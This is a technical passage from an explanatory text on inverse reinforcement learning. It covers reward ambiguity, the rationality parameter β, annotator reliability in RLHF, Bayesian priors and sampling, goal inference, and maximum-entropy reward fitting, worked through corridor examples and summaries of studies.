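The demonstrator who goes right 69 percent of the time in A and 85 percent in B has log-odds of 0.81 and 1.71. At β = 1, x is 0.9 and y is 1.9, so the rewards are 0 in B and 1 in C. For the other demonstrator, x and y are both 1, so the rewards are 1 in both B and C, which is "dislikes A" with 1 added everywhere. Estimating these rewards accurately requires precise percentages. After 100 choices in each room, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.2 for C and about 0.5 for B.

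### One free number per state

Rewards that depend on the action too leave more room for doubt. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much for the maximum causal entropy model. Their first theorem takes any policy that gives every action some probability, and any list of numbers v(s), one for each state. It states that exactly one reward function has this policy as its solution and these numbers as its soft values:

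r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The formula follows from the softmax rule. Dividing exp(βQ) by the sum in the denominator gives exp(β(Q − V)), so each action's Q-value lies below the value of the state by −(1/β) log π. Adding v(s) to (1/β) log π gives the Q-value, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward. The harder part of the proof is checking that an agent with this reward would have v as its values. Cao and colleagues do this by showing that the soft Bellman equation has no other solution.

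Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy has only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, or n(k − 1) in total. This leaves n reward numbers undetermined, one for each state. The corridor has five room-action pairs and two independent probabilities, so three reward numbers are undetermined, one for each room.

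Take the maximum causal entropy demonstrator with β = 1 that wants C. Here are two of the rewards that produce exactly its behaviour:

| Room | Action | Probability | Reward if v is 0 everywhere | Reward if v is 8.92, 9.32, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.41 | −0.89 | 0 |
| A | right | 0.59 | −0.53 | 0 |
| B | left | 0.27 | −1.30 | 0 |
| B | right | 0.73 | −0.32 | 0 |
| C | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

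The last column is the original reward. The column before it is a shaped version of the same reward, because changing v always amounts to potential shaping.

Softmax choice still removes much ambiguity. Once v is fixed, how often the demonstrator makes a mistake determines the penalty for that mistake, which optimal behaviour would leave undetermined.

Skalse and Abate extended this result to Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and to rewards that also depend on where a move leads. For both softmax models, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by moving reward between the outcomes of an action. Neither change alters the ranking of policies, so an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy exactly can work out which of any two policies scores higher under the demonstrator's reward, including policies the demonstrator would hardly ever follow.

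The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used in the environment where the data arose and the demonstrator chooses by the assumed softmax rule. It may matter if the dynamics or the discount factor change, although behaviour in a second, sufficiently different environment can often determine the values left open.

### Careless or indifferent

All these results assume that the observer knows β, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value. The softmax formula contains only the product of β and Q, so doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. The same holds for soft Q-values, because halving β doubles the entropy bonus, so it stays in proportion to the doubled rewards. A demonstrator with β = 1 that gets a reward of 1 for each step in C behaves exactly like one with β = 0.5 that gets 2. A demonstrator that turns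 back from B fairly often may therefore value C only slightly, or may value it highly but make more errors.

An inferred reward of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, so analysts set the scale by convention. Kang, for example, fixes the weight on entropy at 1, which measures reward in units of the demonstrator's randomness. Under this convention, two people with the same goal will appear to want it to different degrees if one is more erratic.

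When several people judge by the same reward, their relative reliability does show in the data. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, study crowdworkers who compare items in pairs, a common way to collect data on which answers of a language model people prefer. With two options, softmax choice makes the probability that worker s prefers item i to item j depend only on

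β_s × (r_i − r_j),

where β_s is that worker's own rationality parameter. A value near 0 describes a spammer who clicks at random, and a negative one describes a worker who tends to pick the worse item. The method estimates all the rewards and all the workers' parameters together, without any questions to which the answer is known in advance. Multiplying the rewards by a number c and dividing every β_s by c changes no prediction, so Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to an average of 0 and rescale them to a standard size after each round of fitting. The algebra also allows c = −1, which reverses the ranking and turns every honest worker into an adversary. Choosing between these two readings requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that most workers try to answer well.

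### Choosing or fitting β

Many researchers simply set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it pays to measure it instead. In their calibration phase, the experimenter tells the person which reward to pursue and watches how well they do it. With the reward known, its size can no longer hide in β, and the observer picks the β that makes the person's choices most likely. (Their model of demonstrations uses soft Q-values, although like many authors they describe it as Boltzmann-rational.)

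Ghosal and colleagues first tried this on simulated people in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colour of each square. Each simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known rewards, and then five times on an unknown one, which the program had to find among 1,000 candidates. The program then planned with its average estimate of the reward, and they measured how much worse its plan was than the best one. When the simulated people were very erratic, a fitted β led to much better plans than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. It also helped with some, but not all, of the simulated biases that softmax choice doesn't describe.

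A study with seven volunteers had a similar result. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls slipped, and the fitted β worked better than the default for them. Comparing two routes was easy, the volunteers did it almost perfectly, and fitting β made little difference. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is in general, but the contrast suggests that modelling one person can require different values of β for different kinds of feedback.

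The value of β also affects whether it is better to ask people to demonstrate a route or to choose between two. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative for careful people, because a demonstration picks one route out of all possible ones. Comparisons were more informative for erratic people, even when β was the same for both kinds of question. Someone who picks almost at random from a huge set will usually pick a route that reveals nothing, but an experimenter can choose the two routes in a comparison so that either answer is useful.

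Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high did much more damage than setting it too low, and they recommend erring on the low side. Their explanation rests on the likelihood, which is the probability that a candidate reward gives to the observed behaviour. When the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and the program becomes more confident in the few rewards that make the mistake look deliberate. They also argue that a low value does no harm if the person is optimal. Their proof leaves out the softmax denominator, however, and strictly speaking a reward that favours the observed choice by a wider margin fits better than the true one. The recommendation still holds in practice, because a low value mostly makes the program less confident in its inferences.

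A single walk through the corridor shows the asymmetry. Suppose the demonstrator goes right from A to B, turns back to A, then goes right twice to reach C. The observer considers only two Boltzmann-rational candidates, "wants C" (a reward of 1 in C) and "dislikes A" (a reward of −1 in A). The demonstrator's true goal is C and its true β is 1.

| β the observer assumes | What the walk suggests |
|---|---|
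| 0.1 | almost nothing (1.01 to 1 for "dislikes A") |
| 1 | 1.7 to 1 for "dislikes A" |
| 10 | 3,300 to 1 for "dislikes A" |

An unlucky walk slightly misleads an observer with the right β, who will recover as more walks come in. An observer who assumes a β of 10 treats one wrong turn as near proof of the wrong goal, because at that β a demonstrator that wants C should almost never turn back. More walks make this worse, since every further slip in B counts heavily against C and the steps in A favour C too weakly to make up for it.

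This seems to contradict a theorem by Skalse and Abate. They proved that an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β, but whose other assumptions are right, still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Assuming a β of 10 instead of 1 should therefore be harmless. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model. For both models, a wrong β is the only mistake about the demonstrator's choice rule that is guaranteed to leave the ranking correct.

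The difference depends on whether the observer lets the size of the reward vary. If the observer assumes a β of 10, a reward of 0.1 for each step in C predicts exactly the same behaviour as a reward of 1 at β = 1. An observer with unlimited data who can consider any reward will settle on 0.1 and be wrong only about the scale. In the table above, 0.1 was not among the candidates, so the error in β caused an error about the goal. The same can happen to any program that searches a fixed list of rewards, as the one in the grid worlds did, or that starts with a prior favouring rewards of a certain size. With only a few observations, even a program that can rescale rewards freely has little evidence for correcting the scale.

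Someone who can't calibrate β therefore has two reasonable options. If only the ranking of policies matters, they can fix β and let the reward take any scale. Alternatively, they can fix the reward's scale and estimate β and the reward together.

### When β changes from one judgement to the next

The reassuring theorem also assumes a single β for all of the demonstrator's choices. This assumption matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's comparisons between a language model's answers and then train the model to score well on it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers commonly give each annotator a separate β, but many assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject. But a person who spots a grammatical error at once may miss a subtle flaw in a legal argument. *Uncertainty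 Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead models reliability as a learned function of the context.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a reward model can rank answers wrongly when β varies between comparisons and the analyst treats it as constant. For example, three answers might really be worth 2, 1 and 0. The middle answer is easy to tell from the worst, so 88 percent of people prefer it. The best answer's advantage is hard to notice, so only 60 percent prefer it to the middle answer, and only 60 percent prefer it to the worst. The majority is right about every pair, yet a reward model with a single β, trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons, ranks the middle answer first, and more data would only make that ranking more certain. This happens because the model needs a large gap in reward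 to fit the middle answer's clear win over the worst, and the best answer has no comparably clear win.

A near-even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to see. We can't tell which from the votes alone. Xing proves that if β may differ for every pair, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the votes perfectly. If people may also have a default leaning, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, then any rewards will fit. When people pay less attention, β is lower, and halving β roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to find out which of two answers is better.

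Real votes show signs of uneven attention. A single β implies that the log-odds of people preferring answer A to answer C equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. Xing found that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, depart from this rule by more than chance would explain. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but so would differences in what voters want.

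The analyst therefore needs some other source of information about when people are reliable. Xing suggests response times and eye movements. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model. It reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter,

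β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

which is close to 1 when D lies well below the threshold θ and close to 0 when it lies well above. The number k sets how abruptly β falls in between. A comparison with β near 0 has almost no influence on the reward.

In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues trained a small language model on thousands of questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated human labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. When β was set separately for each comparison, the trained model answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training. When β was fixed, it answered correctly only about 1.7 percent of the time, whether the value was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, and random values did no better. The choice of fixed value could hardly have mattered, because a constant β only scales the reward.

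Almost all of the improvement depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where it did little better than guessing. Horter and colleagues also used a small number of correctly labelled examples to calibrate the judge and to choose k and θ. The method therefore relies on information that the human choices don't contain, which is how it overcomes the limit that Xing proved.

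That knowledge can be wrong. A doctor who prefers an answer that the judge considers biased may have noticed something the judge missed, and a low β would discard the doctor's judgement. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that their method reinterprets people's choices only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally.

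## Choosing a prior and computing the posterior

An observer usually knows something about a demonstrator's goals before watching any behaviour. For example, people walk into a corridor to get somewhere far more often than to pace up and down in it. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. After watching the demonstrator, the observer updates the prior to a posterior, which gives probabilities for many reward functions, whereas Ng and Russell's methods returned a single reward function.

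### Bayes' rule in the corridor

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(r | behaviour) = P(behaviour | r) × P(r) ÷ P(behaviour).

P(r) is the prior. P(behaviour | r) is the likelihood, which the observer finds by multiplying the softmax probabilities of all the observed actions. This assumes that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and does not learn or change its mind on the way. P(behaviour) is the same for every reward function, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add to 1.

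Suppose the observer of the corridor considers only two goals, "wants C" (a reward of 1 for each step in C) and "wants B" (a reward of 1 for each step in B). A demonstrator that wants B does best to pace between B and A, because entering C would cost it all further reward. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1, the probabilities are:

| Choice | If it wants C | If it wants B |
|---|---|---|
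| right from A | 0.692 | 0.616 |
| right from B | 0.847 | 0.014 |

The observer starts with even odds and sees the demonstrator go right from A. The probability of "wants C" becomes 0.692 ÷ (0.692 + 0.616) = 0.53, hardly more than before, because both goals make that step likely. Then the demonstrator goes right from B, and the probability rises to 0.986. The result depends on β and on the prior:

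| β | Prior for "wants C" | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.986 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.41 |

With β = 0.1, the observer expects so many mistakes that even a step into C is only weak evidence of the goal. The evidence in the last row is as strong as in the first, because at β = 1 the two steps multiply the odds on "wants C" by about 69 whatever the prior. But this raises prior odds of 1 to 99 to only 0.69 to 1. A second identical walk would multiply the odds by 69 again and raise the probability to 0.98. The prior therefore matters less as more data favour the same goal, unless it is exactly 0, in which case no amount of data can raise the probability.

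### What the usual priors assume

A reward function can take any value in each state, so the possibilities can't all be listed as they can with two goals. Ramachandran and Amir proposed five priors for this case. The first four in the table treat the reward in each state as a separate draw from the same distribution.

| Prior | Probability density, up to a constant | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
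| Uniform | the same for every r from −R_max to R_max | only a range |
| Gaussian | exp(−r² ÷ 2σ²) | most rewards are modest in size |
| Laplace | exp(−\|r\| ÷ 2σ) | most states have almost no reward and a few have a large one |
| Beta | 1 ÷ √(x(1 − x)), where x = r ÷ R_max | each reward is close to 0 or close to the maximum |
| Ising | exp(−J × [sum of r(s)r(s′) over neighbouring states] − H × [sum of r(s)]) | neighbouring states have related rewards |

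Ramachandran and Amir recommend the Beta prior for planning problems, in which a few goal states have a high reward and the rest have little. But their formula is symmetric, which implies that, on average, half of the states are goals. An asymmetric version would match their description better. The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. With the signs as printed here, J must be negative for the prior to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states.

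One test of the Ising prior used simulated adventure games, in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state is described by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact often have the same reward. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The rewards inferred with the Ising prior were clearly more accurate than those inferred with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

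A prior can also assume that states with similar features have similar rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun used such a prior in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, and their program learned from the demonstrations which features matter. They tested it on a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths, the program learned rewards that worked as well as the true one. A method limited to weighted sums of features did worse, because no weighted sum can express this rule.

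A prior can also encode common sense about a situation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) assumes that agents are more likely to pick goals that are close to them. For a demonstrator that starts in A, this prior would favour B over C.

None of these priors is neutral, even those that treat all states alike. Under independent bell curves, the demonstrator's policy in the corridor is optimal 41 percent of the time, although it is only one of four possible policies, so the prior favours that policy before the observer has seen any behaviour. A prior can also give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same preference. A Laplace prior with 2σ = 1 makes "dislikes A" 2.7 times as probable in the form (−1, 0, 0) as in the equivalent form (0, 1, 1).

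### Where the data have no say

Potential shaping changes a reward without changing any softmax probability. The original corridor reward and the shaped one, which gives no reward for being in C and penalises departures from habit, therefore have the same likelihood for every possible walk. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds, however many walks we observe.

The odds then depend on nothing but the prior. The next table applies several priors to the five room-action rewards.

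| Prior | Odds on the original reward against the shaped one |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −2 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Laplace, 2σ = 1 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | certain, because one shaped reward is −1.71 |
| Any prior that allows only state-only rewards | certain |

With the Gaussian prior, a mixture of 78 percent of the original reward and 22 percent of the shaped one is slightly more probable than the original, because squaring penalises one large number more than several small ones. An observer who reported the most probable reward would say that the demonstrator mostly wants C but also dislikes breaking its habit, though no walk could support or refute the claim about habit.

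Adding a prior makes the inverse problem well posed, in that it has exactly one posterior. But where hypotheses have equal likelihoods, the posterior odds between them come entirely from the prior. An observer can identify the conclusions that depend on the prior by repeating the calculation with a different one. "Wants C" comes out more probable than "wants B" under any prior that gives both a reasonable probability, whereas the odds against the shaped reward change from row to row.

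In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim show how much the choice of prior can matter. They drew rewards for the regions of a grid from a Gaussian distribution and gave the observer ten recorded walks of 50 steps each. In the four set-ups where Ramachandran and Amir's method finished, replacing a uniform prior with the true Gaussian one cut the error in the inferred reward to about a quarter. The policies based on these rewards improved in two set-ups and got worse in the other two. The prior thus matters more for inferring goals than for copying a skill.

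### PolicyWalk, step by step

In the two-goal example, the observer can add up the probabilities by hand. With a continuous range of rewards in hundreds of states, P(behaviour) is an integral that no one can compute exactly. Ramachandran and Amir avoid it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible answers that visits each one about as often as its probability warrants. Their version, PolicyWalk, works like this:

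1. Lay a grid with spacing δ over all reward functions, pick a random point on it, and find the optimal policy for that reward.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point at random, which changes the reward slightly.
3. Compute what the Q-values of the current policy would be under the new reward. This is cheap, because the values of a fixed policy are weighted sums of the rewards.
4. If some action now looks better than the one the policy takes, update the policy, starting from the old one. The reward has changed so little that a few rounds are usually enough.
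5. Divide the posterior probability of the new reward by that of the old one. If the result is 1 or more, move to the new reward. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the result, and stay put if the move fails.
6. Go back to step 2, keeping a record of the rewards visited.

P(behaviour) cancels in the division, so the program never has to compute it. Suppose the random walk has reached the reward (0, 0, 1) in the corridor, the observer has seen the demonstrator go from A to C, and the prior is uniform. The program then proposes raising the reward in B to 0.1. The change would make the observed behaviour slightly less likely, with a ratio of 0.99, so the program almost always accepts it.

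Ramachandran and Amir's formula wrongly treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant, although it depends on the reward. After a walk from A to C, leaving out the denominator would favour a reward of 1 in every room over "wants C" by 18 to 1, because that reward makes all Q-values large. The full softmax, which Choi and Kim use, favours "wants C" by 2.3 to 1.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk's random walk needs to converge grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to be inversely proportional to the number of states. They consider this harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But if β stays fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled demonstrator choose more randomly, so the guarantee covers large problems only when the demonstrator's behaviour is close to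 random.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

An apprentice has to pick one policy even if the posterior is spread over many rewards. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it minimizes its expected loss by planning as if the posterior mean reward were the true one. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is best for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value over the posterior.

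This policy may not serve the most probable goal. The observer who started with a prior of 0.01 now gives "wants C" a probability of 0.41, so the mean reward is 0.59 in B and 0.41 in C. An apprentice standing in B can pace and collect 0.59 on every second step, for a total of 3.1, or collect 0.59 once and then 0.41 on every step in C, for a total of 4.3. It should go to C, although "wants B" is more probable. Pacing is better only when the probability of "wants C" is below 0.32.

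Ramachandran and Amir tested the whole method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They used two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy was optimal, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk used a uniform prior, which was slightly wrong for these rewards. Its inferred rewards were still much closer to the true ones than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and the policies based on them lost much less reward. In a 16-state problem, the posterior also closely matched the actual distribution of rewards that led to the same behaviour.

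Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can contradict the data. In their example, five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action tends to move the agent right, and the other returns it to the left end. The demonstrator always chooses the first action, which is optimal. The observer knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the middle states have none, and its prior is centred on the true values. Yet an agent that plans for the posterior mean chooses the second action in the leftmost state. Both true values lie close to the limits of the allowed range, so averaging raises the low one and lowers the high one.

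Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward instead of the mean, and this choice leads to the right policy in their example. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm also returns the most probable reward, under a Laplace prior, when the demonstrator's whole policy is known and optimal. But a posterior often has several separate peaks, and the highest one may contain little of the total probability. The theorem about the mean also still holds in Choi and Kim's example. The mean gives the smallest loss on average over all the rewards the observer considers possible, but it can still give a poor result for the true one.

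### Faster ways to the same posterior

PolicyWalk has to keep solving the forward problem as the reward changes, which takes too long in large environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the order with ValueWalk, a program that proposes Q-values and then uses Bellman's equation to compute the matching reward, with one subtraction per action. In the corridor, Q-values of 9 for going right from B and 10 for being in C give a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in B. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used PolicyWalk where the rewards had a simple structure, but used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward.

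In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replace the random walk with a neural network that outputs a bell curve for each Q-value. They train the network until the curves fit both the behaviour and the prior, then convert the curves to rewards. The method is the first in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to work from raw images. On the video game Pong, it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for a leading method that gives no probabilities.

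To check whether the fast method's probabilities were accurate, Bajgar and colleagues compared its results with ValueWalk's on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each. A range that should contain the true reward 90 percent of the time did so in 90 percent of states. For an earlier fast method, the figure was only 52 percent, so that method was badly overconfident. This tests the calculation but not the choice of prior, because the experiment drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution, as the prior assumes.

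On the same grids, the policy planned for ValueWalk's mean reward beat the truly optimal policy on average over the posterior, but not under the true reward. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible score under the true reward, it scored 75 under the true reward. Averaged over all the rewards in the posterior, it scored 112 and the truly optimal policy scored 64, because the optimal policy went through states that the demonstrator had never visited, where the observer had to allow for large penalties.

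### Which of a few goals?

Often the observer only needs to know which of a few goals the demonstrator is pursuing, not the reward of every state. The observer can then solve the forward problem once for each goal and compute the posterior exactly, as in the two-goal corridor. Psychologists call this kind of inference inverse planning and study it as a theory of how people work out one another's intentions.

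Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. The participants heard that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of them. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

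Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with the posteriors of a Boltzmann-rational model under different priors over goals. The table gives the correlations.

| Prior over goals | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal sometimes changes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| There may be a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
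| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The participants considered routes that the alien could have taken but didn't. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked round the wall instead of through it, they thought it less likely that the alien was heading for the goal behind the gap. The last row shows a simple rule of thumb that ignores the rest of the path. It does well in the first experiment because it usually gives the same answer, but it fails in cases like this one.

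No single prior was best in all three experiments. The prior with stops suited the third, in which the alien sometimes made the same detour from several starting points. A goal with enough stops can explain any path perfectly, so the prior has to give each stop a low probability. A detour is then evidence of a stop only if it is long or repeated.

The prior also affected the best-fitting value of β. In the first experiment, β was 0.5 when the prior assumed a fixed goal and 2.0 when it allowed the goal to change. If the observer's list of goals is too simple, the observer treats the demonstrator's detours as mistakes, and the demonstrator seems more careless than it is.

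These correlations show that people's judgements resemble Bayesian inference, but not that the judgements were right, since the aliens had no goals. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) found a similar match with newer methods. In its main experiment, 60 people saw an agent's action on a set of coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the agent was aiming for, or inferred an action. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.88.

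### Demonstrators that plan badly

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator computes perfect Q-values but sometimes chooses a worse action anyway. People more often make mistakes in the planning itself, because they don't think far enough ahead. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled a demonstrator that searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the first part of the most promising plan it has found, and then searches again. It may use its only key on the nearest door and discover too late that it needed the key for another one.

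One goal-inference program starts with a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the demonstrator reaches its end or departs from it, and gives more weight to guesses that match the observed behaviour. This takes much less computation than solving the whole forward problem for every goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer an agent's goals from ten paths through a maze with doors, keys and gems. In six of the paths, the agent took a detour or failed. The program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-rational model. When the agent turned back to fetch a different key, people and the program both revised their inferences about which gem it wanted. The Boltzmann-rational model did not, because it gives a fairly high probability to retracing steps by mistake.

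They also measured how often each method ranked the right goal first when given three quarters of a path. The last column is for a Boltzmann-rational model with an unfair advantage, because it was given the observed paths in advance and could concentrate its computation on them.

| Task | Goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, paths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
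| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann-rational model did badly mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations in such large environments. Its assumption about errors was a smaller problem, since the version given the paths beat the limited planner on every task. Earlier, after a quarter of the path, the limited planner was ahead of that version in three of the four tasks, for example by 74 to 44 percent with the doors and keys. This test favoured the limited planner because its own model had generated the imperfect paths. On paths from five human players, it still found the right goal 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent with the blocks.

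Another approach is to learn how people pursue each goal, including their mistakes and habits. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of a person who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north. One day the person leaves home and walks east, which is the way to work but also an equally short way to the grocery. A model of optimal behaviour doesn't distinguish between the two goals, but someone who knows the habit will guess that the person is going to work.

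Elhadad and colleagues trained a separate imitation policy for each goal and checked which policy best matched a new, incomplete path. They built a version of the grocery example in a small grid world and showed the programs 20 to 40 percent of each path. Their method always identified the goal, while one based on optimal Q-values did no better than chance. When the demonstrators made needless turns and there were six possible goals, the simplest version of their method scored 0.84 out of 1 after 30 percent of the path, against 0.57 for the Q-value method. With two goals and optimal demonstrators, the Q-value method did slightly better than that simplest version. To learn the demonstrators' habits, the observer needs recordings in which the goal is already known, seven per goal in the grid world.

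### When the right goal is missing from the list

All these methods divide the probability among the goals on the list, so an observer can be confident in a wrong goal when the true one is missing. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor dislikes A, but the observer considers only "wants C" and "wants B". One walk from A to C gives "wants C" a probability of 0.986, as before, and further walks will push it towards 1. The observer can't detect the mistake from the posterior, only by checking how well "wants C" predicts the behaviour. At β = 1, this demonstrator turns back from B about twice as often as "wants C" predicts.

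Language models can remove the need for a hand-made list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier method, GOOD, in which a language model simulates the user under each candidate goal. The program uses the resulting likelihoods in Bayes' rule, and adds and removes goals as the conversation continues. The new goals still need priors, and a goal generated to explain what the user has just said will fit that statement well.

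Language models can also replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot has to work out which structure its human partner is trying to build. A language model generates likely human actions for each possible structure, and the robot updates its beliefs by comparing these actions with what the person did. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal, but the likelihoods are only as accurate as the language model's predictions.

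Those guesses vary in quality. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) reports cases in which a model was given a single move in a block-stacking puzzle. In one, the model sensibly gave every goal the same likelihood, because the move could have been a step towards many of them. In another, it favoured goals involving the block that had just moved, although that block was not prominent in the true goal.

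Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, model agents with short programs instead of goals. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. A language model writes many short Python programs that might explain what an agent has done so far. Bayes' rule then weights each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions and by a prior that favours shorter programs. In a grid world and a household simulator, the method predicted agents' next actions up to 50 percent more accurately than the alternatives, and it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. An observer who also wants to know why an agent acts as it does must still infer a goal.

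## Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Computing a full posterior takes a lot of computation for an environment the size of a city's road network, and an observer with thousands of recorded trips often wants just one reward that fits them. The usual method for finding one is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model taxi drivers' routes.

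### Matching the demonstrator's averages

The method starts from Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features of a route might be its miles of motorway and its number of left turns. If f(path) is the list of these counts and θ is the list of weights, then

reward(path) = θ · f(path) = θ₁ × (first count) + θ₂ × (second count) + …

Two drivers with the same average counts collect the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A model that reproduces the demonstrator's average counts therefore does as well as the demonstrator, even if nobody knows the demonstrator's weights.

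A single best route usually can't reproduce the averages in the data. If drivers take the motorway on 80 percent of trips and a local road on the rest, a program that always picks the best route will use the motorway on either all trips or none. Matching the average takes a mixture of routes, and many mixtures can match it. Suppose there are two motorway routes and one local road, and the only feature is whether a route uses a motorway. Shares of 80, 0 and 20 percent match the data, and so do 10, 70 and 20, or 40, 40 and 20. But the first mixture implies that drivers avoid the second motorway route, which the average motorway use doesn't support.

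Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the most entropy among all those that satisfy the constraints, a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Here that is 40–40–20, with an entropy of 1.05, compared with 0.50 for 80–0–20.

### From entropy to reward

The calculation is short when every action has a certain outcome. We want the probabilities P(path) that maximise

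−[sum of P(path) × log P(path)],

subject to two constraints: the average of f(path) must equal the demonstrator's average, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique is to add each constraint to the formula with a multiplier, θ for the features and μ for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero gives

−log P(path) − 1 + θ · f(path) + μ = 0.

Solving for P(path) gives

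P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(path)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

We introduced the multipliers θ only to enforce the match, but θ · f(path) has the same form as the assumed reward, so we can read θ as the reward's weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. This is softmax choice with β fixed at 1, applied to whole paths.

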